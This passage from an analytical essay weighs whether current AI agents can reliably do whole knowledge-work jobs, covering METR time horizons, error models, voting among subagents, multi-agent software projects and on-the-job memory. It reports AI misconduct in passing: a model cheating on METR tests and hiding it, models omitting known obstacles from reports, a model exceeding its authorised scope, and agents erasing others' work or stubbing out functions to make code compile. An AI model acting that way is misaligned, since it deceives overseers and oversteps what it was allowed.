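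The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already imprecise, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Changing the tasks also shifts the results somewhat. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models with a larger set of tasks in January, and most of the new values fell within the old confidence intervals.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested before. It exploited flaws in the test software, extracted answers it wasn't meant to see, and tried to hide what it had done. Its 50% horizon is 11.3 hours if those runs count as failures, 71 hours under an intermediate treatment, and over 270 hours if they count as successes. Counting them as successes makes the model appear to pass most of the long tasks, so the fitted curve crosses 50% at a task length far beyond any METR had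 tested. The Decoder reports that METR trusts none of these values and doesn't think the model is far ahead of its rivals.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus argues that METR's graph doesn't address reliable performance because it requires success only 50% of the time. He adds that METR's tasks would still be hard enough to separate the best models if it required 80% or 95% success. This is a fair criticism of what people infer from the graph. It weakens premise 2 less, because that premise starts from occasional success and adds compute, but a defender of the premise still can't cite a 16-hour horizon as evidence of dependable work.

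Mistakes also matter less in METR's tasks than in most jobs. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin cites METR's own list of ways the tasks differ from real work, one of which is that very few are "punishing", meaning that a single mistake seldom has serious consequences. A programmer can rerun a failing program, but an accountant who emails confidential salaries to a supplier can't take them back. The p<sup>n</sup> formula, which treats every error as fatal, may therefore describe some office work better than METR's tasks.

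METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, because an experienced employee who knew the project would need less time. This is partly why horizons on real work look much shorter. Naam, a technology writer, estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests. He gives Mythos Preview 4 hours at 80% on METR's chart, rather than 3 hours 6 minutes, but both are far longer than his estimates for real work. Success rates on professional work are also generally modest. In Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

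### Ord's constant-hazard model

Toby Ord, whose estimates of agents' hourly cost came up earlier, proposed a simple explanation for the link between length and failure in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He supposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human time, however far it has already got. Statisticians call that chance a hazard rate. If it is a constant λ, the agent's chance of getting through a task of length t is e<sup>−λt</sup>. This equals one half when t is the 50% horizon, so λ = ln 2 / T<sub>50</sub>, and therefore

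S(t) = 2<sup>−t/T<sub>50</sub></sup>

This is p<sup>n</sup> again, with minutes in place of steps. An agent's success has a half-life, like a radioactive atom, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate S:

t = T<sub>50</sub> × log<sub>2</sub>(1/S)

The 80% horizon should thus be 32% of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one sixty-ninth of it. For a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50%, that means about 5 hours at 80% and 14 minutes at 99%. If this is even roughly right, a model that can sometimes do two days' work can be trusted without checks only on tasks of about a quarter of an hour.

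The model can be compared with measured values at 80%. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives both horizons for GPT-5, and *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* (The Decoder) gives both for Claude Opus 4.5.

| Model | 50% horizon, measured | 80% horizon, predicted | 80% horizon, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min |
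| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 h | At least 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min |

All three models' success rates fall below 80% on shorter tasks than the formula predicts, so the models are less reliable on short tasks than Ord's model implies. But their success rates still reach 50% at the predicted task length, so the decline from 80% to 50% must be more gradual than the formula predicts. If that continues, the models will do better than the formula predicts on very long tasks.

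One reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. An agent that always succeeded at half the tasks of every length and always failed at the other half would score 50% on both five-minute and five-week tasks. Real agents seem to be partly like this. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If errors accumulated at random, far more of the tasks would have had mixed results, so length can't be the whole explanation.

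In OpenAI's records of its own research, success also falls more slowly with task length than the constant-hazard model predicts. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of tasks needing two to four hours of human work. Tasks needing four to eight hours are about twice as long, so the model predicts a success rate of 46% squared, or 21%, but OpenAI's estimate was 35%. In March the estimated rate was 23% for the shorter tasks and 13% for the longer ones, for which the model predicts 5%. This isn't a clean test, because researchers may give agents different kinds of work at different lengths.

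The difference becomes very large for a job that takes a month of work, or about 160 hours. For a model with Mythos Preview's two horizons, taking the first as exactly 16 hours, Ord's formula gives a 2<sup>−10</sup> chance of success, or about 0.1%. METR's logistic curve, drawn through the same two horizons, gives about 12%. With a perfect verifier and a fresh start on each attempt, a 95% chance of at least one success would take 23 attempts at 12% and about 3,000 at 0.1%. Premise 2 therefore looks reasonable on METR's curve, but the number of attempts needed under Ord's formula would make it very expensive to run the model this way.

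Nobody has the data to choose between those two numbers. Both are extrapolations to ten times the task length beyond which METR no longer trusts its measurements. The gap for Mythos Preview could be noise. Its measured 80% horizon would fit Ord's formula exactly if its 50% horizon were 9.6 hours, and the interval for Opus 4.6 was wide enough to make an error of that size unsurprising. The GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 figures show a gap in the same direction, but METR measured all three models with similar tasks and the same type of curve, so they aren't three independent confirmations.

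The 99% estimates are no more reliable. The logistic curve gives Mythos Preview a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes instead of 14, and gives Opus 4.5 about 7 seconds, which is hard to believe. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result completely. The 14-minute figure is best treated as an illustration of how much more demanding 99% reliability is than 50%.

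METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate to horizons at lower reliability. If a 99% horizon of 14 minutes doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach a month of work in just under three years. That would support a prediction that AGI will arrive soon, but the intelligence-complete argument is about models that already exist.

### Errors that the agent repairs

The best reply to the p<sup>n</sup> calculation is that an error need not be final. An agent that loads the wrong exchange rates may see that the totals look odd, find the mistake and redo the work. Suppose it makes an error with probability e at each step and repairs a fraction r of its errors before they do any harm. Then

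P(whole job right) = (1 − e(1 − r))<sup>n</sup>

With an error rate of 1% per step and no repairs, a 100-step job succeeds 37% of the time. If the agent repairs nine errors in ten, it succeeds 90% of the time. Repairing errors can therefore help as much as avoiding them, and test-time compute helps with both, since the agent can use it to review its work.

METR's description of a typical long task suggests that agents already recover from many of their own mistakes. METR gives the example of debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. No agent could complete hours of such work if its first wrong fix ended the attempt.

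Even without repair, small improvements per step can produce much longer runs. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, show this by turning the formula round. The number of steps a model can complete with an overall success rate s is

n = ln s / ln p

At 99% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of completing a task of 69 steps. At 99.5%, it has the same chance of completing 138 steps, and at 99.9%, nearly 700. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% therefore lets the model do tasks ten times as long at the same success rate, though the improvement would look too small to matter on a test of single steps.

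They also ran an experiment that tested how well models carry out a plan, separately from how well they make one. Each model received a dictionary that paired words with numbers. At every turn it had to look up some words and add their numbers to a running total, which required no outside knowledge or planning. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller models were almost perfect on the first turn.

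Accuracy per step also fell as the experiment went on, partly because models made more mistakes when they could see their earlier ones. Sinha and colleagues confirmed this by planting errors in the history. The steps were therefore not independent, and the simple formula was too optimistic. Making the models larger didn't fix the problem, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it. This is direct evidence for premise 2, although adding up numbers is a very narrow task.

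People make mistakes too, and firms have long used double-entry bookkeeping, second signatures and annual audits to catch accountants' errors. It would be unfair to demand 99.995% accuracy from a model when its human colleague makes several mistakes a week and the finance director catches most of them. Premise 4 allows the model the ordinary help that an employee gets, which surely includes having its work reviewed.

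Still, people may be better than agents at correcting earlier mistakes. Ord suggested this after noticing that the success rate of METR's human testers fell more slowly as tasks got longer than a constant hazard rate predicts. The comparison is rough, because testers sometimes gave up on long tasks for reasons unrelated to ability.

This repair depends on the agent noticing the error. If one mistake in ten is of a kind the agent never detects, r can't rise above 90%, however many times the agent rereads its work. At a 1% error rate, the agent would then get a 1,000-step close right only 37% of the time. To get it right 95% of the time, it would have to catch about 99.5% of its mistakes. Voting among several agents can remove stray errors, but it doesn't help with an error they all make.

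Mistakes are unusually easy for an agent to notice in software, because a faulty program often crashes or fails a test, whereas an accounting accrual that is 20% too low produces no error message. METR's time horizons come from automatically scored tasks, where mistakes tend to be visible, so they probably overstate how well agents recover from mistakes in work that lacks a good way to check the results.

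TechRadar reports in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* that OpenAI's agents often need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. Such a mistake is worse than a visible failure, since the firm may rely on the work before anyone notices the error.

An agent may also notice a problem and not report it. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Its safety documentation, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, acknowledges that the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. An accountant who can't find an invoice should tell the finance director. If a model doing that job leaves the missing invoice out of its report, the firm can't correct the error in the usual way. More attempts or higher accuracy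 per step wouldn't necessarily fix this failure of reporting.

### Measuring reliability directly

A success rate leaves out most of what an employer would want to know about reliability. Two agents can both process 90% of invoices correctly, even if one fails at random and the other always fails on the same type of invoice. The firm can route that type to a person, but it can't do the same for random failures because it can't predict them.

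Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues tried to measure these differences in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), borrowing ideas from fields such as aviation, where failures are dangerous. They divide reliability into four parts and propose twelve measures. Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it copes when someone rewords the instructions or a tool breaks. Predictability is whether it can tell when it is likely to fail, and safety is whether the harm is limited when it does.

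A February study tested 14 models on two sets of agent tasks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. This is probably the best direct evidence for the objection, because it shows that average scores can rise a long way without an agent becoming much more dependable. However, the study is too early to cover Astra. It also tested off-the-shelf agents, so it doesn't show what happens when someone spends a hundred times as much compute on making an agent reliable, which is what premise 2 is about.

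Inconsistency is a drawback for employers but helps premise 2, because repeated attempts can fix a failure only if the agent sometimes succeeds at the same task. GPT-5 succeeded about half the time on METR's two-hour tasks, with mixed results on a third of them. If a perfect verifier chose among many attempts, that third could become successes, raising the overall rate to about two thirds. The remaining third of tasks would need something other than repetition.

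That ceiling might be too low. As with the unsolved Erdős problems, GPT-5 may have been able to complete some of the tasks it never completed, since a model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt fails six times in a row 53% of the time.

Predictability may be the most useful of the four for a firm. Suppose an agent prepares 100 entries and gets 90 right. If it marks 12 as doubtful and these include nine of the ten mistakes, the accountant can check only those 12 and leave just one error, making the work about 99% accurate even though the agent is no better at bookkeeping. But if the agent is equally confident about every entry, the accountant has to check all 100, and a person is again supplying much of the competence that the model should have under premise 4.

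### Staying within authorised scope

An employee also has to stay within what the job allows. An accountant who closes the books on time but borrows a colleague's password to do so has not done the work reliably. The same applies to a model with access to a company's ledger and email. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests was partly this kind of failure, because it reached some of its answers by methods the task didn't permit.

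OpenAI has held back a model partly because it was unreliable. In late September 2026 the company shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October, according to a Wall Street Journal account reported by Reuters. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Broader safety concerns also contributed to the decision, but the case shows that a developer can consider a model capable enough to release but not dependable enough.

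More compute can make this problem worse. If each run has a 0.1% chance of doing something unauthorised, the chance of at least one breach is about 10% over 100 runs and 63% over 1,000. The 0.1% rate is invented. The same formula explains why repeated attempts are so effective at finding a right answer. A verifier can discard bad drafts afterwards, but it can't undo a payment that a run has already sent. It can prevent one only by checking each action before the agent takes it.

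A defender could reply that restraint is separate from intelligence, since many brilliant people ignore instructions. This reply works for a definition of AGI based on ability alone, such as the one in the *Nature* comment, but less well for premise 5, which refers to a knowledge worker's tasks. Almost every such job requires staying within one's authority.

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI did release, has not settled the matter. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi writes that it can solve extremely hard problems but is poor at working out what the user wanted, and that "mission creep", where the model takes on more than anyone asked for, is common. This is one commentator's judgement, not a measured rate. A firm could limit the damage by giving the agent fewer permissions, but the agent needs to change the ledger and send email to close the books.

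## Dividing a job among subagents

If one agent becomes unreliable over a job that takes weeks, a firm can give thirty subagents short tasks instead. Each subagent then has to stay accurate only briefly, but it sees only part of the job. Premise 3 therefore depends on whether subagents working on separate parts can together complete a job that requires an understanding of the whole.

AI safety researchers were studying this question before language models could do much paid work. Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center, imagined a person who answers a hard question by asking copies of themselves easier ones, and each copy can consult further copies. He hoped people could use such a scheme to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, because nobody would have to understand the whole problem. The research organisation Ought called the idea "factored cognition"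 and tested it with human participants.

For *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Ought wrote short arguments for claims about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. Participants could still expose some bad arguments, because arguments for false claims often contained an implausible step. But they disagreed so much about which steps were valid that Ought considered the method brittle, even for arguments with only a few steps.

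OpenAI tried a similar division with a language model in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). A version of GPT-3 summarised a book section by section, then summarised the summaries until only one was left. The results were sensible, but they matched the quality of human summaries for only about 5% of books. Part of the difficulty is that the model summarises each section without seeing later ones, so it can leave out details that turn out to matter. In a detective novel, for example, its summary of chapter two might omit the gardener who is later revealed as the murderer.

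Both experiments are too old to show what current models can do. Ought's participants made errors in their parts of the task, and a model that summarises one chapter lacks context from the rest of the book. Voting can remove many errors but can't supply that missing context.

### Voting on every step

Division lets the harness remove an error before later steps build on it. Suppose three subagents do every step separately, and the harness keeps the answer that at least two of them give. If each subagent has a 1% chance of error, and the errors are independent, the chance that two or more are wrong is

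3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

The formula for accumulated errors then gives a 100-step job a success rate of about 97% instead of 37%. Each additional pair of votes cuts the error rate by a factor of about 30.

| Votes per step | Error per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Nearly 0 |
| 3 | 0.03% | 97% | 74% | Nearly 0 |
| 5 | 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 0.005% |
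| 7 | 0.00003% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 71% |
| 9 | 0.000001% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 99% |

Taking nine votes per step uses nine times as much compute as taking one, which is a small increase for making a hopeless job almost certain to succeed. Voting on finished jobs would work far less well. At a 1% error rate, only about one 1,000-step run in 23,000 contains no errors, so there would hardly ever be a correct version to choose.

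In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied this method to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2<sup>20</sup> − 1). Reasoning models working alone had rarely got past five or six discs.

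A fresh run of GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length, chose each move. Its prompt contained the current position, the previous move and a strategy for the whole puzzle, and it had to return one move and the resulting position. The harness collected answers for each move until one was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded any answer that was badly formatted or over 750 tokens long, because both were signs that the model had become confused. The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

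If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, requiring a lead of k votes gives

P(step right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)<sup>k</sup>)

With p = 99.9% and k = 3, this is about one error per billion steps, or a 99.9% chance of completing the 20-disc puzzle. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each step of a much longer job needs only a little more computation. But voting works only if the right answer is the most likely one, and premise 1 doesn't guarantee that because it requires only occasional success.

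The puzzle also suits the method unusually well. Meyerson and colleagues knew every step in advance, each step had exactly one right answer, and a short list of discs described the current state completely. They put the strategy in every prompt because they wanted to test whether models could execute a known plan. A few lines of ordinary code would also solve the puzzle. Closing the books is different, because somebody has to work out the steps, and two good accountants may estimate the same unpaid cost differently. *LEAD* (2026) tests dividing a job into single moves on the Towers of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, another puzzle with a known solution.

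In a small follow-up, Meyerson and colleagues had the agents work out how to divide the task themselves. Some agents proposed ways to split a multiplication into two simpler problems, others voted on the proposals, and the system repeated this until the pieces were small enough to solve. With enough votes, it got every five-digit multiplication right and about 95% of six-digit ones. This is closer to what premise 3 requires, although people already know how to divide multiplication into simpler problems.

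### Shared errors and missing context

The voting calculation assumes that subagents make mistakes independently. Copies of one model have the same weights and often nearly the same prompt, so they may make the same mistakes. Suppose each copy makes random errors on 0.9% of steps, and every copy makes the same error on another 0.1%. Three votes per step then give a 100-step job an 88% chance of success, compared with 97% if all the errors were independent. No number of votes can raise that chance above about 90%, or above about 37% for a 1,000-step job.

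Even the Towers of Hanoi experiment had some shared errors. In a preliminary test of 10,000 moves, no move went wrong in both of two runs. But in the full run, the first two votes were both wrong more often than if errors were independent, at least until the harness discarded suspicious answers. Move 10,241 took 18 votes. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues reproduce for that move, the model read one peg's list of discs from the wrong end and mistook the bottom disc for the top one. They suggest rewording the prompt between votes and using different models to make the errors less alike.

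In the month-end close, every copy might assume that an invoice dated 2 January belongs in January's accounts, even though it is for December's electricity. They would then all vote for the wrong month. One subagent that had read the contract would be more useful than nine that hadn't.

Someone therefore has to decide what each subagent should read. If the planning agent sends a 50,000-token briefing to all thirty subagents, together they read 1.5 million tokens before any work starts, and each begins with the long context that dividing the job was supposed to avoid. A summary uses fewer tokens but may omit the contract. The subagents could ask one another for missing facts, but thirty of them form 435 pairs, and a subagent can't ask about something it doesn't know is missing.

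The best general argument for premise 3 is that firms already divide work among people who see only part of it. Meyerson and colleagues mention the iPhone, whose supply chain relies on about a billion people. But a knowledge worker's job is already the result of such division. Firms tend to keep tasks that depend on the same knowledge in one job, so a single job may be harder to divide than the firm's work as a whole. For example, the accountant who reconciles the travel account also remembers that the sales team moved its conference to Singapore, which could explain why travel spending doubled.

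### Teams compared with single agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. In independent teams, agents worked separately and the harness joined their answers without checking them. In centralised teams, an orchestrator assigned and checked the work. In decentralised teams, agents debated as equals, and hybrid teams combined an orchestrator with some discussion between agents. The study tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations. Teams and single agents had the same tools, prompts and overall compute budget.

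| Task | Single agent's success rate | Change with the worst team | Change with the best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −39% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's rate, so +81% means a rise from 35% to 63%. Across all tasks and teams, the average change was −0.3%.

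Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read company filings, another can follow news about regulators, and a third can study the effect on operations. The orchestrator combines their findings. The Minecraft tasks, however, mostly consist of steps that depend on one another. A single agent could make a diorite wall by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the wall. A team of three assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although the third could see both, and the team used up its budget on messages.

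Teams also had advantages that the average score doesn't show. Errors from forgetting an earlier fact were between 16% and 25% for single agents but 8% for centralised teams, so a good orchestrator can preserve context better than one agent working alone. On the web research tasks, a team with strong subagents and a weak orchestrator did better than a team with a strong orchestrator and weak subagents. This is mild evidence against the worry that one bad planner will ruin the whole job.

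Kim and colleagues also report that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. That threshold is uncertain, because the statistical effect behind it was no longer clearly significant when they allowed for similarities between results from the same set of tasks. On office tasks, a team could also still do slightly better than a single agent that succeeded 63% of the time.

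These losses don't refute premise 3. Each attempt used only about 4,800 reasoning tokens on average, which a team had to share, whereas the intelligence-complete argument allows far more. The models date from 2025, and no team had more than nine agents. The Minecraft teams also failed partly because the study required them to divide work that one agent did better. A good orchestrator that was free to choose would have given that work to a single agent.

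Coordination still takes more work as teams grow. Single agents took about 7 turns per task and centralised teams about 28, and Kim and colleagues extrapolate to 157 turns for a team of ten. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds a similar limit in building web applications. Token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and then rose, while total use rose throughout. The title refers to Fred Brooks's 1975 book, which observed that adding people to a late software project makes it later. These results concern efficiency, so they count most against the affordable version of the argument.

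### A C compiler built by sixteen agents

In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a chip. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that the work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The compiler was 100,000 lines long, could compile Linux for three families of chips, and passed 99% of most compiler test suites. Carlini thinks it would have cost far more to write it himself.

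No agent was in charge. Each one started with an empty context, read the progress notes, chose what seemed to be the next problem, and claimed it by writing a small file so that no other agent would take it. When it finished, it merged its changes with the other agents' changes, and the harness started a new session. Some agents had standing jobs, such as removing duplicate code or criticising the design.

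This worked well while there were hundreds of separate tests to fix. It stopped working when the agents reached the Linux kernel, which was a single huge task for them. All 16 found the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this with a test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with the new compiler, so any failure had to come from the selected files. Each agent could then look for different bugs in different files.

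Carlini's change poses a problem for premise 3, because the agents could do the pieces but a person had to work out how to divide the job. He also wrote the specification and put most of his effort into the tests and the harness. He says the tests had to be nearly perfect, or the agents would solve the wrong problem. He shortened the test output so that it didn't fill their context, and added a quick mode because they would otherwise spend hours running tests. When new features kept breaking old ones, he added stricter checks.

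The compiler also has faults that come from its overall design. Even with every optimisation on, it produces slower programs than GCC does with all of them off. It relies on GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, because its own code for that stage exceeded 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. Carlini tried hard to fix several such problems, but the fixes often broke something else. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, was generally impressed in a review relayed by Willison (2026), but he concluded that automating the writing of code makes design and stewardship more important.

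### Moving Bun to another language

The port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, was larger and more directly useful. Bun consisted of 535,496 lines in a language called Zig. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had troubled Bun. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner estimates that the move would have taken a small team a year. He did it in 11 days with about 50 automated workflows, mostly using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, so he was testing his employer's product.

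Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how each pattern in the old code should look in the new one. Agents then examined every data field to determine when the program should free its memory, and wrote down the answers for other agents to use. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two reviewed it and a fourth made corrections. The reviewers saw the changes without the writer's reasoning, and their instructions were to assume the code was wrong. This stops a reviewer from accepting the writer's explanation, but their errors still aren't independent, since the same model did both jobs.

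Up to 64 agents worked at once. Within two minutes of the start of the full run, some of them were using commands that hid or erased the others' unfinished work, so Sumner banned those commands. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, agents replaced some of the difficult functions with empty ones, so he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.

The agents did handle some problems that concerned the whole program. Sumner wanted to split Bun into about 100 parts, but many of them depended on each other in circles. One workflow decided where the tangled code should go, and another moved it. This exposed about 16,000 compiler errors, which the harness sorted by part and distributed among the agents. (The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* gives about 1,600, but Sumner's own log supports the higher number.)

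Bun's existing tests were at least as important as the agents. They make about a million checks, and because they are written in TypeScript, they could run unchanged on the Rust version. In the first two days of full automatic testing, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Sumner monitored the agents for most of the 11 days, and when he found a bad pattern, he usually changed the workflow instead of correcting the code by hand. He says Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code has run on the new version since June and hardly anyone noticed the change. In a July post, Willison (2026) reported finding an unreleased Bun version number in his copy of Claude Code, which supports the claim.

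This is strong evidence that subagents can complete a job that would take a team a year. It is weaker evidence that they can divide any job, because the old program was already divided into files and showed exactly what each file should do. Sumner also knew where a port was likely to go wrong, because he had written the first version of Bun.

A defender of premise 3 can reply that much office work resembles a software port. A month-end close, for example, involves the same accounts and mostly the same suppliers as the month before, and its totals have to match. A firm could reasonably expect thirty subagents to reconcile thirty accounts. The comparison fails for parts of the job that have no earlier version to copy, such as deciding whether a lawsuit has become serious enough to report, which requires weighing facts from several accounts at once.

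### Noam Brown on agent swarms

The largest reported case of dividing a job among agents is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem. In *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), a September podcast interview, host Dwarkesh Patel says 10,000 agents used 130 billion tokens over 88 hours. He estimates that one person thinking full time would need 4,000 years to process as many tokens. OpenAI's proposed proof still has a mismatch between its Lean code and the written paper.

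Brown, who now works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, describes a swarm as a way to use test-time compute in parallel, because nobody wants to wait three years for a single agent to finish reasoning. Companies hire teams for the same reason. He accepts that a swarm is less efficient than one agent reasoning for as long as it needs, because no member has all the context. On this account, subagents mainly save time and don't give the model an ability that a single agent with unlimited time and memory would lack.

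Patel says he is surprised that so many agents didn't lose more effort to coordination. Brown replies that there isn't yet very good science on multi-agent systems of this size. The studies with up to nine agents can't fill that gap, and because the model is unreleased, outsiders can't repeat the run with one agent or a hundred to see how much using 10,000 helped.

The swarm is also very different from the scheme that Ought tested, in which participants judged single steps of an argument. If the agents shared the work equally, each used 13 million tokens, or about 41 tokens a second for 88 hours, which is enough for a long investigation of its own. If the proof holds, the swarm's success may therefore depend as much on how far each agent could get alone as on how the swarm divided the problem.

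## Environments, memory and learning on the job

No matter how a firm divides the month-end close among subagents, they can use only what the model learned in training and what they find at the firm. Premise 4 holds that the environment can supply what the model did not learn in training. Whether that helps the argument depends on the kind of environment.

Giving a model a working environment doesn't change its weights. A model that can't close the books only because it has no login to the ledger already has the ability to do the job, just as an accountant who has left her laptop at home still knows how to do accounting.

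If "environments" means training environments, then "given the right environments, it could do any job" is a forecast about the model after further training, which would change its weights. The right training might make many weaker models capable too, so this is a very permissive standard. Similarly, a school leaver could audit a company after several years of training, but is not an auditor now.

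The intelligence-complete argument is about released models, whose weights normally stay fixed while they work. Whatever such a model learns at a firm has to go into its context (the text it can take in at once) or files. A defender can object that an accountant's brain changes as she learns, yet she remains the same accountant. That would be a good reply if the model updated its own weights from each day's work, because the updating would then be part of the system.

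### An assistant in its sixth month

In the best-known version of the continual-learning objection, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argues that people become useful over months by examining their failures and making small improvements, while a model starts every session from the same weights. He compares working with a model to teaching the saxophone by giving each pupil one attempt and then handing written advice to the next. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like learning, argues that a context window can't replace lasting changes to the weights when the learner has to go far beyond its training. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which is evidence of the same gap, although that model dates from 2025.

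The usual reply is that long contexts, written notes and retrieval (searching stored files for relevant passages) can serve the same purpose. Suppose a model joins the firm's accounts team in January and reads and writes a total of 200,000 tokens each working day. By the end of June it has processed about 25 million tokens, or 25 times what fits in a million-token context. It therefore has to keep nearly all its experience in files and find the right passage when it needs it.

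*When the Harness Decides Success* (Lencevicius, 2026) tested when losing old context matters. In short simulated episodes, an agent saw a fact early on and later needed it to choose among ten options. One harness kept the whole history, and another dropped the oldest turns. With the shortened history, gpt-6-luna, a cheap OpenAI model, succeeded in all 200 episodes when it could look the fact up again, but in only 7.5% when it couldn't, which is about chance. A small Anthropic model succeeded in all 200 episodes when it could look the fact up and in none of 200 when it couldn't.

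In June, the model should do well with anything it can find again, such as contracts, invoices and old emails. It may even have an advantage over the person, who won't remember most of them. But if the finance director mentioned in a March phone call that the firm was about to drop a supplier, the model can use that fact in June only if someone wrote it down.

Even when invited to take notes, gpt-6-luna with the shortened history succeeded in only 28.5% of the episodes where it couldn't look the fact up again. Its notes contained the fact in 21.5% of those episodes, and whenever they did, it used the fact correctly, so its weakness was in deciding what to write down. A harness that also summarised old turns raised success to 92% for facts the model had worked out from clues, but only to 43% for facts it had been shown. These were exploratory results from a cheap model in artificial episodes,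 but an office assistant could easily fail in the same way, because nobody knows in advance which remarks will matter months later.

The firm could record and transcribe every meeting so that the model could look up any remark. This is a legitimate use of premise 4, because the firm would be supplying information rather than accounting skill.

By June the person has also become better at the work. She reconciles the travel account in an hour instead of a day, and she can spot an estimate that looks too low without being able to say why. Notes can hold an explicit rule, such as that one supplier always bills December's electricity in January, but they are less suited to the kind of skill the saxophone pupil needs. It is unclear how much of accounting requires that kind of skill, since firms already teach a good deal of the work through written procedures. The model can also give its notes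 to thirty subagents at once, whereas the person would need weeks to train thirty colleagues.

A convincing test would leave one unchanged model at a firm for six months and compare how well it closes the books in June with how well it did in January. But the best measurements discussed here cover hours or days.

### What twelve hours of experience adds

In July 2026, researchers at ByteDance Seed, the AI research division of TikTok's owner, measured how much agents improve while they work. *EdgeBench* (Deyao Zhu, Xin Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran five models on 134 tasks, giving each model three 12-hour runs per task. The agents worked for about 38,000 hours across all the experiments. The tasks cover science and machine learning, software, optimisation, formal mathematics, games and professional knowledge work. Human experts took an average of 57 hours per task on those where their time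 was recorded. The 19 knowledge-work tasks come from finance, education, healthcare and law, and each would take an experienced professional about three days.

Each agent could run its own tests and submit work to a separate judge, which checked it against hidden criteria and returned scores, error messages or comments. The weights stayed fixed, so each agent could learn only through its context and files.

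Individual runs were uneven, with long plateaus and sudden jumps, but the average best score over all tasks followed a smooth "log-sigmoid" curve:

S(t) = S<sub>max</sub> / (1 + (t<sub>mid</sub> / t)<sup>β</sup>)

Here t is the time spent working and S(t) is the best score so far. S<sub>max</sub> is the ceiling that the curve approaches, t<sub>mid</sub> is the time at which the score reaches half the ceiling, and β sets how steeply it rises. The formula is easier to interpret when rearranged:

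S / (S<sub>max</sub> − S) = (t / t<sub>mid</sub>)<sup>β</sup>

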